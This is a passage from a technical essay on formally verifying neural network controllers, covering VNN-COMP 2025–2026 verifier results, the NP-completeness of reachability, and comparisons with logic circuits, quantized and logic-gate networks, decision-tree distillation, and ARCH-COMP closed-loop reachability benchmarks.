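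A verifier can split a problem by dividing the range of the inputs or by considering separately the cases where a neuron is on and off. PyRAT, a tool from the French research agency CEA, uses the first method for small networks and the second for large networks with ReLUs. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, borrows a technique from SAT solvers. When a combination of neuron settings leads to a contradiction, it records the reason and skips every later combination that would fail for the same reason. α,β-CROWN builds each split into its bound calculation and adds inequalities, called cutting planes, to tighten the bounds.

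VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, gives some idea of how much the splitting contributes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a deliberately simple entrant that looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. This entrant proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because some of the people who supplied problems had removed those that simple bounds could settle.

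How hard a problem is also depends on the verifier. On one problem about a small collision-avoidance network, each tool received the same weights and the same property, but PyRAT took about 2 seconds, another tool took 99 seconds, and three gave no answer within the 116-second limit.

### The worst case

The reachability problem is to determine whether a network maps some input that meets given linear conditions to an output that meets other linear conditions. If the second set describes unsafe outputs, then "no" means that the network is safe. The problem is NP-complete. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

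A problem is in NP if someone can check a "yes" answer quickly, given the right evidence. When the question is whether a network has an unsafe input, the pattern of which ReLUs are on can serve as evidence, because linear programming can then check whether any unsafe input fits that pattern. The input itself works less well because it consists of real numbers, which could in principle need endless digits. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves that the problem is in NP for every activation function made of linear pieces and fills a gap in an earlier argument.

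The other half of the result says that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a Boolean formula can be true. The proof turns a formula into a network. Take the clause "A or B or not C", and give the network inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ between 0 and 1. The neuron

$$\text{ReLU}(1 - a - b - (1 - c)) = \text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$$

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, provided that all three inputs are exactly 0 or 1. To rule out values in between, the network also calculates $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(2a - 1)$ for each input $a$. This equals the distance from $a$ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and so it is zero only at the two ends. Add up all these quantities for all the clauses and inputs, and the total can reach zero exactly when the formula can be true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every formula.

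That construction needs only one hidden layer. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem also stays hard under simple specifications and tight restrictions on the weights. A shallow network can therefore still be hard to verify.

This result shows that any complete verifier will be slow on some networks. It doesn't show whether search tends to produce such networks, so it doesn't make verifying trained networks hopeless, as people sometimes conclude. A person, not a search, designed the networks in the proof, and every neuron has a short, exact description, such as "outputs 1 if this clause is false". This is a problem for the first view, because the parts have perfect contracts and verifying the whole network can still take exponentially long. Contracts help when they let a person or program check parts separately, but the clauses in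 these networks share variables, so checking one clause at a time establishes very little about the whole.

### How large a network the tools can handle

VNN-COMP 2026 took place in July. Its main track had 24 benchmarks, which are sets of related problems, with 467 networks and 3,373 problems in all. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, which averaged about 140 seconds. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

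α,β-CROWN won, with 3,164 problems solved, or 93.8%. In 1,982 of them it proved the property, and in the other 1,182 it found a counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming assistant based on a language model.

The winner's results varied a great deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
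|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | under 30 s | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 1,200 s | 100% |

Size alone predicts the results poorly. The largest network had roughly two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner solved all 18 of its problems. In some of those problems, only one pixel can change, so most of the network's neurons can vary only a little. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound tightly with straight lines than a ReLU is, and they account for 77 of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved.

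The results for controllers are encouraging. Both leading tools solved all 338 problems in the four main-track benchmarks that come from control. These networks are small by the standards of image recognition, with at most about 200,000 parameters and six inputs. But most of the problems concern a single pass through the network or one step of the plant, while a proof about a closed loop may need thousands of steps or a certificate.

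Some of the contestants' networks had also been adjusted before the tools received them. The vision transformers are unusually shallow and narrow because their suppliers expected full-sized ones to be too hard to verify. Another benchmark comes from databases, where a "learned index" uses a tree of small networks to find a record. The first network's output determines which of the others is used, and many verifiers can't handle that selection step. The suppliers therefore trained one larger network to replace the tree. They gave up a division into parts to make verification possible, which is the opposite of what proponents of the first view would recommend.

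A year earlier, the same tool solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems (95.4%), according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The drop to 93.8% is misleading because the main track gained eight benchmarks, including the transformers. On the 16 benchmarks in both years' main tracks, the share rose from 95.4% to 96.5%. Most of the gain came from the CIFAR-100 classifiers, where the number of problems solved rose from 129 out of 200 to 160. This comparison is still rough because some problems and rules changed.

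Progress is clearer over a longer period. When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, checking a single property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems, each within two minutes.

### Wrong answers

A proof can replace an understanding of the network only if the program that produces the proof is reliable. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 wrong answers because of a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck had none, although a language model wrote much of its code.

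These counts may miss more false proofs than false claims of a violation. A tool that claims to have found a violation must supply the input, so the organisers can check the claim by running the network on it. A tool that claims a proof supplies nothing they can check, so they can refute a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Before the competition, the benchmark's suppliers had removed every problem for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that this makes it a poor test of soundness. Nobody has an independent way to check ACT's 200 proofs, and the tool gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, though it may have a much better method for transformers.

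The 2025 results contain a similar case that can be partly resolved. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 problems received both answers. Under the strictest rule for accepting counterexamples, the organisers counted none of NNV's answers as wrong. When they allowed for rounding errors of one part in a million, they counted 19 as wrong.

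As one remedy, suppliers can plant a counterexample that ordinary search methods are unlikely to find, so that they know the right answer in advance. SoundnessBench, one of the 2026 benchmarks, does this in some of its problems, and α,β-CROWN made its one error on this benchmark. In the longer term, the organisers plan to require a written proof for each claim of safety, which a smaller and simpler program could check. Engineers would have to trust the checker but not the whole verifier.

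### Whether origin still predicts difficulty

The main objection to this view is that a network's origin can affect how long verification takes, even if the verifier's algorithm does not use it as an input. Suppose that one search method tends to produce networks whose bounds are tight, and another tends to produce networks that need millions of splits. Engineers would then have a good reason to ask where a network came from.

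There is good evidence that the training method affects how easily a network can be verified. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) changes what training rewards, so that more neurons stay on, or stay off, across small changes to the input. A verifier never has to split such a neuron into on and off cases. On three standard sets of images, networks trained this way generally took less time to verify, and the verifier proved more of their properties. However, a short verification time does not always mean that the property was proved. For networks trained with a well-known competing method, verification sometimes finished quickly because the verifier soon found that the property was false.

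But the name of the training method doesn't predict very well how hard a network is to verify. For one VNN-COMP benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with one method designed to make networks easier to certify. He then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 properties per network. With small permitted changes to the image, it timed out on 6.6% of properties for one network and 14.3% for a wider version. For networks of the same two widths, trained and verified with changes four times as large, it timed out on only about 1.3%. The four networks learned from the same images, yet the highest timeout rate was more than ten times the lowest. The networks with few timeouts also classified far fewer images correctly, about 57% compared with about 84%.

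Defenders of the view can reply that all of these effects are visible in the weights. An engineer can calculate how many neurons stay on or off, or run the verifier and see how long it takes. Once the engineer has these measurements, the network's history adds nothing to them.

A program called ReluSplitter supports this reply. It takes an existing network and rewrites it so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The toy controller shows how that is possible. For every number $x$,

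$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) - x = 0,$$

so adding this expression to $u$ changes nothing about the controller's behaviour. Plain intervals, however, give the expression a range of −2 to 2, and the range for $x'$ grows from between −1.5 and 1.5 to between −3.5 and 3.5. Add the expression ten times and the bounds become worthless, although the controller still does exactly what it did before. Nobody trained the network again, so the extra difficulty must come from how the weights represent the function.

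The reply is convincing for a network that already exists, but less so for an engineer who has yet to choose a method and so has no weights to measure. The ReluSplitter example even strengthens the objection in one respect. A search that scores only behaviour gives the plain controller and the padded one the same score, so it does not favour the one that is easier to verify. Designers don't automatically favour it either, but they can if asked, and a search can if its score includes ease of verification.

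### The missing comparison

The competition shows that the same tools can handle networks from very different sources. Most of its networks came from gradient descent, but suppliers generated one set at random, built another from Boolean formulas and made a third with ReluSplitter. α,β-CROWN solved every problem in those three sets. None of the published descriptions mentions an evolved network.

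A brief literature search also found no study that ran evolved and gradient-trained networks through the same verifier. The theory gives only a partial idea of what such a study would find. In simulations with networks of up to eight hidden layers, Whitelam and colleagues averaged the weights from many evolutionary runs and got essentially the network that gradient descent produces, with a closer match for smaller mutations. The averaged network should therefore be about as easy to verify as the trained one, but engineers usually deploy a single evolved network, whose weights still contain random drift.

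The kind of drift that Hoy and colleagues found in language models could loosen a verifier's bounds, as the padding does in the toy controller, but it might equally have no effect. Verifiers' rules for deciding where to split could also matter, since developers have tuned them mostly on networks trained by gradient descent. An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving both kinds of network the same layout, task, property and time limit, and comparing how many proofs finish.

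## Neural network weights and logic gates compared as objects of proof

Chip designers were proving properties of logic circuits decades before anyone tried to do so for neural networks. A logic circuit is made of Boolean gates, which each compute a simple function of a few bits. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of them is. A circuit may also have memory elements, which hold bits from one step to the next. Both search and people can produce circuits as well as weights. Comparing circuits with weights therefore helps show whether a searched controller is hard to verify because search produced it or because of what it is made of.

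### The toy controller in three bits

A chip that works in small whole numbers can't run the rule $u = -0.5x$ exactly. Suppose that the state is a three-bit number from −4 to 3, and that the controller subtracts half of it, rounded down:

$$x' = x - \lfloor x/2 \rfloor$$

Rounding down turns 0.5 into 0 and −1.5 into −2, so the eight possible states lead to these next states:

| $x$ | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
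|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x'$ | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every next state is between −4 and 3, so the state stays in range forever. The table is a complete proof, provided it lists the exact results of the subtraction. Checking only the stored values would never reveal a number out of range, because a three-bit memory would store 5 as −3.

The real-valued law $x' = 0.5x$ also makes every starting value converge to 0. In the three-bit version, 1 leads back to 1, so a state that starts at 1, 2 or 3 ends up at 1 and never reaches 0. If each unit stands for 0.25 on the original scale, the system stays at 0.25. A proof that the real-valued law converges to 0 would be correct, but its conclusion would be false for the chip.

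Search did not cause this failure, and a designer can fix it by rounding the correction away from zero. The controller then subtracts 1 from state 1, and every state reaches 0 within three steps.

The original rule needs only four gates. In the usual encoding, the bits $b_2$, $b_1$ and $b_0$ count for −4, 2 and 1, so 101 means −3. The next state is

$$c = b_1 \text{ AND } b_0, \quad b_0' = b_1 \text{ XOR } b_0, \quad b_1' = b_2 \text{ XOR } c, \quad b_2' = b_2 \text{ AND NOT } c.$$

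### Clauses, solvers and joined circuits

To verify a larger circuit, engineers translate it into clauses, which are lists of conditions of which at least one must hold. The gate $c = b_1 \text{ AND } b_0$ becomes three clauses:

$$(\neg c \lor b_1) \;\land\; (\neg c \lor b_0) \;\land\; (c \lor \neg b_1 \lor \neg b_0),$$

where $\neg$ means "not", $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". All three hold exactly when $c$ has the value that the gate would produce. The formula grows in proportion to the number of gates, whereas a table of all inputs doubles in length with every extra input bit.

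The engineers then add clauses for the opposite of the property and run a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies every clause. The solver sets one variable, works out which other values the clauses force, and repeats. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a new clause that rules out the combination of values responsible, and undoes some of its earlier choices. If no assignment satisfies every clause, the property holds.

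Suppose the engineers want to know whether the three-bit loop can get stuck anywhere except 0. They need a state with $b_0' = b_0$, which is possible only if $b_1 = 0$. Then $c = 0$, so $b_1' = b_2$, and $b_2$ must be 0 as well. The state can't be 0, so $b_0 = 1$, and the solver returns the stuck state $x = 1$.

Often the property to prove is that two circuits do the same thing, such as a designer's correct but large circuit and a smaller version produced by software. To check this, engineers feed the same inputs to both circuits, connect each pair of matching outputs to an XOR gate, and combine the XOR outputs with an OR gate. The joined circuit outputs 1 exactly when the two originals disagree. If the solver proves that no input makes it output 1, the circuits are equivalent.

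In the toy circuit, for example, ordinary addition would calculate the top bit as $b_2 \text{ XOR } (b_2 \text{ AND } c)$, while the four-gate version uses $b_2 \text{ AND NOT } c$. The two always agree, because both give 0 when $b_2 = 0$ and the opposite of $c$ when $b_2 = 1$.

These checks work on circuits far too large to test exhaustively. Vasicek (2015), in *Cartesian GP in Optimization of Combinational Circuits with Hundreds of Inputs*, used them to accept or reject each change while evolving smaller versions of 100 existing circuits. The largest had 16,158 gates and 2,176 inputs, so its full truth table would have $2^{2176}$ rows. Each candidate differed from its parent by a small mutation, so the solver had to examine only the part of the circuit that the mutation could affect. Random tests exposed most faulty candidates before the solver had to run. But on five of the circuits, even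 2,048 random inputs failed to expose the faulty candidates more than half of the time.

A circuit with memory needs more than this, because its output also depends on earlier inputs. Engineers use model checking to prove properties of such circuits. One method chains copies of the circuit, one per time step, and uses a SAT solver to look for a bad state within that many steps. Induction can cover unlimited time by showing that the property holds at the start and that no step can break it.

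Convergence is also easier to settle when there are finitely many states. A three-bit run that never reaches 0 must eventually repeat a state, so it is enough to look for a loop that avoids 0. The same is true of larger circuits, but one with 100 memory bits has about $10^{30}$ states, too many for a solver to list. A system whose state is a real number may never repeat a state.

### What continuous values make possible

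Neural network verifiers calculate bounds that rely on continuous values. By bounding each ReLU with straight lines, a verifier could prove the exact range of the toy network without splitting any cases. The same method is nearly useless for clauses. If every bit can take any value from 0 to 1, a clause such as "$a$ or $b$" becomes the inequality $a + b \ge 1$, and "not $a$" becomes $1 - a$. Setting every variable to one half then satisfies every clause with at least two entries, so linear programming cannot rule out a solution to a formula made only of such clauses, even when none exists.

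Continuity also lets a test cover more than one point. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the output by more than $L \times d$. For the toy plant under $u = -0.5x$, the next state has Lipschitz constant 0.5. The 201 tests from −1 to 1 are 0.01 apart, so every possible start is within 0.005 of a tested one. The tested next states never exceed 0.5 in size. Together with the Lipschitz constant, the tests therefore prove that no start can lead to a state larger in size than $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.005 = 0.5025$.

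The contrived controller with a spike passes the same 201 tests, but its constant is about 2,000. The next state could then differ from a tested one by as much as 10, so the tests prove nothing. For a large network, simple ways of calculating the constant often give a figure too high to be useful. A circuit may have no useful constant. In a parity circuit, which reports whether the number of 1s is odd, changing any single input bit changes the output.

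Continuous values also help verifiers find failures, since a verifier can use gradients to adjust an input so that the output moves closer to violating the property. The simplest entrant in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe found 1,007 counterexamples this way, compared with 1,182 for the winner.

### What gates make possible

Each gate in the toy circuit reads two bits, so its clauses are short. When a solver reaches a contradiction, the reason may involve only a few variables, and the clause the solver learns from it can rule out a huge number of other combinations. A neuron in an ordinary network usually reads every neuron in the previous layer. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the competition have 300 neurons in six layers, so most neurons read 50 others, and any of the 50 may be part of the reason for a contradiction.

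Logic gates have exact meanings. If the chip stays within its electrical rules, which Thompson's evolved circuit did not, a proof about the gates covers every result the chip can produce. A proof about a neural network usually assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but the machine running the network rounds them.

The third advantage is that chip designers often have an older or simpler version of a circuit to compare it with. Equivalence to that version is a complete specification, since it fixes the output for every input. Most networks have no such reference version, so engineers have to prove a list of separate properties and may leave out one that matters.

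Some networks do have a reference to check against. Engineers trained the collision-avoidance networks to replace a lookup table that took up too much memory. But the networks only approximate the table, so a check for exact equivalence would fail, and someone has to decide how much disagreement is acceptable. The 2026 competition introduced a new format for properties, VNN-LIB 2.0, which can refer to several networks at once. This makes it easier to pose a comparison between a network and a smaller version of it as a standard problem.

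### Boolean formulas inside networks

These advantages don't make either representation easier to verify in the worst case. The proof that network verification is NP-complete turns a Boolean formula into a ReLU network, and one of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, uses that construction to test verifiers.

Edoardo Manino, who supplied the benchmark, generated 100 formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas had a solution. Each network has two outputs, one for false clauses and one that detects inputs strictly between 0 and 1.

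The part that detects intermediate inputs is easy to get wrong. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that an earlier published version used the condition

$$\text{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1 + \varepsilon) \le \varepsilon$$

to keep $x$ near 0 or 1, for a small number $\varepsilon$. At $x = 0.5$ both terms are zero, so the condition holds there too. In fact it holds for every $x$ from 0 to 1 and excludes nothing.

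Four tools solved all 100 problems. Among the others, NNV found all 50 solutions but proved none of the 50 impossible cases, and PyRAT proved 39 of them. An ordinary SAT solver would normally settle formulas of this size in a fraction of a second. The formulas may also be easier than they look. In a related benchmark, Manino and colleagues built each impossible formula from an obvious contradiction by repeatedly replacing a clause $C$ with the pair "$C$ or $x$" and "$C$ or not $x$". Reversing those steps gives a short proof that the formula is impossible. The results therefore show that translating a logical problem into weights can hide its structure from a verifier, but they are weak evidence about the hardest formulas.

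### Networks with few bits

Many networks compute with small whole numbers instead of close approximations to real numbers, which saves memory and power. Converting a network to this form is called quantization. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes a typical neuron in such a network. The neuron adds up its weighted inputs, divides by a power of two, rounds down as the three-bit controller does, and limits the result to the range from 0 to a fixed maximum.

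A quantized neuron with 8-bit outputs computes a step function with up to 256 levels, whereas a ReLU has only two linear pieces, so linear programming becomes extremely inefficient. Engineers also can't prove a property for the real-valued network and assume that it still holds after quantization. In earlier work with Mirco Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner built a network that meets or violates its specification depending on the number of bits, and they found the same effect in networks used in practice.

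Henzinger and colleagues also prove that verifying the quantized network exactly is PSPACE-hard when the specification may refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe it also includes harder ones. The researchers suggest that this hardness explains why verification tools handle much smaller quantized networks than real-valued ones.

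That explanation is weaker than it sounds because the proof relies on numbers that can be far wider than those in real networks. It starts from formulas of the form "for every $a$ there is a $b$ such that...", and stores the whole table of answers for $b$ in a single number. With $k$ "for every" variables, that number may need $2^k$ bits. The network's description stays short only because it gives the width as a number, and writing $2^k$ in binary takes only about $k$ digits. Real quantized networks use perhaps 4 to 8 bits. At a fixed width, the problem is in NP, because anyone given the bits of an unsafe input can check it quickly by running the network.

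There is a gap between the tools, but better translation narrows it. Henzinger and colleagues first calculate the range of values that each neuron can take. They then fix any value that can't vary, use no more bits than each range requires, and remove redundant calculations. On two standard image benchmarks, this made verification up to a thousand times faster than earlier bit-exact methods. Verifiers for real-valued networks also calculate such ranges, so work on either approach can help the other.

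Binarized networks are an extreme form of quantized network that restricts weights, signals between neurons, or both to −1 and 1. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) notes that verification then reduces to a SAT problem. But a single neuron can still require many clauses. A neuron with nine inputs outputs 1 if at least five of them agree with its weights, and stating "at least five of nine" directly takes 126 clauses. With hundreds of inputs, the list becomes too long to use, so engineers have to add a counting circuit for every neuron.

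The 2026 competition included three binarized networks that recognise traffic signs, each with roughly a million parameters or more. α,β-CROWN solved 36 of the 45 problems, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. One reason may be that a binarized neuron's output jumps from −1 to 1, and straight lines give only loose bounds on a jump. These results don't show that it is hard to prove properties of binarized networks in general, because at most nine of the properties could have been true and the competing tools were built mainly for networks with smoother functions.

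### Circuits that learn by gradient descent

Logic gate networks combine undirected search with small, exact parts. A program wires up layers of two-input gates at random and leaves the wiring alone, and gradient descent then chooses what each gate computes. There are 16 possible functions of two bits. During training, as *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) explains, each gate outputs a weighted mixture of all of them:

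$$o = \sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i\, f_i(a, b),$$

where the weights $p_i$ are positive and add up to 1. The functions also accept values between 0 and 1. AND can become $ab$, for instance, and XOR can become $a + b - 2ab$. These are smooth, so training can adjust the weights gradually. Afterwards, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight, and the result is an ordinary circuit. Nobody planned what any gate would do, just as nobody plans what a neuron does.

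Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, tested how well a SAT solver copes with such circuits. They trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five tables of data about people:

| Dataset | People | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 16 | 2 |
| Adult | 46,033 | 7 | 2 |
| Law School | 21,982 | 9 | 2 |
| COMPAS | 60,798 | 8 | 3 |
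| Adult, five classes | 195,665 | 7 | 5 |

Each number in the data becomes a row of bits in which larger values have more 1s, so similar numbers differ in only a few bits. Each class has its own block of output gates, and the network's prediction is the class whose block outputs the most 1s. The network's confidence is that block's share of all the 1s in the output.

One of the properties was fairness. If the network is confident about one person, it must put anyone who differs only in, say, ethnicity in the same class. In symbols, for all pairs of inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in the protected feature,

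$$\text{conf}(x) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(x'),$$

where $\kappa$ is a chosen threshold. To check this, the researchers joined two copies of the same network, much as engineers join two circuits for equivalence checking, and added small sorting circuits to count the 1s. They then searched for the lowest threshold at which the solver could prove the property. The other property, robustness, allowed small changes in the numerical features instead.

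For two example models, one of them with 900 gates, each fairness check took less than 10 seconds. The full search for a threshold took longer, but finished within eight hours for every dataset except German Credit. On that dataset, the search timed out for almost all networks with more than 100 gates per layer, although they were no larger than those for the other datasets. Kresse and colleagues suspect that the number of numerical features matters. They also found that solving time rises sharply with the number of output gates, because these determine how finely the confidence can vary.

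The exact representation seems to have reduced accuracy very little. Even the smallest networks generally matched or beat the conventional networks in one earlier study of the same data, though on COMPAS this took more than 100 gates per layer. On Adult, enlarging the output layer raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.4% but made proofs much slower.

The evidence that logic gates are easier to verify is less direct. Kresse and colleagues could not reproduce the running times in that study, so they did not compare speeds. Another study of conventional networks had reported only failures and timeouts, but it required fairness at every level of confidence, which is harder to satisfy than fairness above a threshold. Some of the new guarantees also held trivially, because for the larger permitted changes on the Adult dataset, no input could reach the confidence at which the robustness proof applied.

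The networks have no memory, and the datasets have little in common with control tasks. Kresse and colleagues name controllers as a next step. According to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), other researchers have since extended logic gate networks to recurrent ones, which feed signals back from one step to the next. Verifying recurrent networks over unlimited time would require model checking.

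### Replacing a network with a tree

Engineers can also let search produce a network and then train something simpler to copy it, a method called distillation. The best-known early example for controllers is VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018. It trains a neural network by reinforcement learning and then trains a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, to imitate it. The tree runs in the simulator, the network supplies the action it would have chosen in each state the tree visits, and these state-action pairs are added to the training data for the next tree. States in which a wrong action would lose more reward get more weight.

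Trees are convenient for proof because each path through the rules assigns one action to a simple region of states. A tree for the toy plant might set $u = -0.5$ when $x$ is above 0.5, $u = 0.5$ when $x$ is below −0.5, and $u = 0$ otherwise. In the first case the next state lies between 0 and 0.5, in the second between −0.5 and 0, and in the third the state doesn't change. These three short checks prove that $x$ stays in bounds. They also show that $x$ needn't converge, since the controller does nothing between −0.5 and 0.5.

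The decision trees of Mike Wu and colleagues only mimicked their networks, but VIPER runs its tree in place of the network. Where the two disagree, the tree may perform worse, but a proof about the tree still holds for the controller that runs. A small tree may be unable to copy a complicated controller well, and a large one has many more paths to check.

Later methods often skip the copying. SYMPOL, which Sascha Marton and colleagues published in 2024, trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues had a language model search for the 59-line landing program without first training a network. Researchers still use distillation, now also to produce logic circuits.

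### How much is left for search to explain

The different forms can be set side by side:

| Form of controller | What one unit reads | Effect of rounding | Usual method of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Often a whole layer | Outside the usual model | Linear bounds and splitting |
| Quantized or binarized network | Often a whole layer | Part of the model | SAT or related solver |
| Logic gate network | Two bits | None inside the network | SAT solver |
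| Decision tree | Usually one measurement at a time | Little, since it mostly compares numbers | One check per path |

Search can produce every form in the table. The differences between the rows come from representation, so they remain whichever search method engineers use. Someone who wrote a dense network's weights by hand would still face loose bounds and rounding, and the three-bit controller failed to converge even though every gate in it had a clear purpose.

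The lack of a reference design has more to do with search, mainly search that starts from nothing. Vasicek's evolved circuits always had a reference, because each started as a working circuit. They also kept most of that circuit's internal signals, which makes equivalence checking much easier because a solver can match signals between the two circuits and check them in stages. A circuit built by search from random gates would have few signals to match, even if it computed the same function.

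Even circuits that engineers design can be hard to verify. Two multipliers built on different principles are notoriously hard to prove equivalent, because their intermediate results don't correspond. A design is harder to verify the further it is from anything already proved, and nothing keeps an undirected search that starts from random weights or gates close to proved designs.

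## Proving what a controller does over time

A proof about one pass through a network covers only one decision. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input, so the system can fail even if a property holds for every decision. In the toy plant $x' = x + u$, the rule $u = -2.5x$ always pushes $x$ towards zero, and a verifier could prove this for every $x$. But the next state is $-1.5x$, so the rule overshoots zero by more each time. From a start of 0.1, the state leaves the range from −1 to 1 at the sixth step.

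To prove what a controller does over time, engineers can compute, step by step, every state the closed loop can enter. They can also look for a certificate, which reduces a claim about all future steps to conditions on a single step, or use induction, sometimes over several steps at once.

### Following every state at once

The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter from given starting states. With $u = -0.5x$ and starting states between −1 and 1, the state lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step and between −0.25 and 0.25 after two. For a network connected to a nonlinear plant, tools can rarely compute these sets exactly, so they compute larger sets guaranteed to contain them. If the larger set avoids all unsafe states, the system does too. If it includes an unsafe state, the result is "unknown", because the real system might never reach that state.

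Each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set, so the excess can build up. Plain interval arithmetic treats $u$ and $x$ as unrelated, so its range for the toy plant grows by half at each step. After ten steps the range is about ±58, although the true state is within ±0.001.

*Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) calls this the dependency problem and distinguishes it from the wrapping effect, which comes from the shape of the sets. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, and a tool encloses each result in a box with horizontal and vertical sides. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

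Tools reduce these errors with more flexible shapes. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses sets with curved edges that record how the variables depend on each other. Other tools use Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the error. Splitting the starting set also helps, but halving the range of each of six variables produces 64 pieces. GoTube, a tool in the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024), avoids passing errors from step to step, but its guarantee is only statistical, at a chosen confidence level.

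### What reachability tools can prove about neural controllers

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of verification tools for continuous and hybrid systems. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a controller switching modes. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. The controlled systems had up to 12 state variables, and the longest time horizon was 40 seconds. No network had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

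| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 58 min | No proof |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | No proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | Proved in 2 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 8 s |
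| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No proof | No proof | No proof |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Smaller starting set only | No proof | No proof |

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking the range of each uncertain starting variable to a hundredth of its original width.

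The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a controller is to verify. The balanced pole has only four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA succeeded after each starting range was shrunk to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume.

In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's speed must never exceed $0.2 + 2n \times \text{distance}$, where $n = 0.001027$. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of proofs to this nonlinear limit. The starting set also leaves little room for error, since at its most extreme corner the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. Simulations looked stable, but the set CORA computed grew until it was useless.

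The two navigation controllers have the same layout and task, but one came from ordinary reinforcement learning and the other learned from whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster than the first.

Small changes in how the loop works can reverse a verification result. A fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its output continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each output constant until the next decision. On a single pendulum, the other three tools proved the property, and immrax found a violation. Both results can be correct because the tools analyzed different systems.

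Progress since 2025 has been limited. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks, and the tools that returned in 2026 settled essentially the same problems. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach's time on one double-pendulum problem fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### A spacecraft approaching its target

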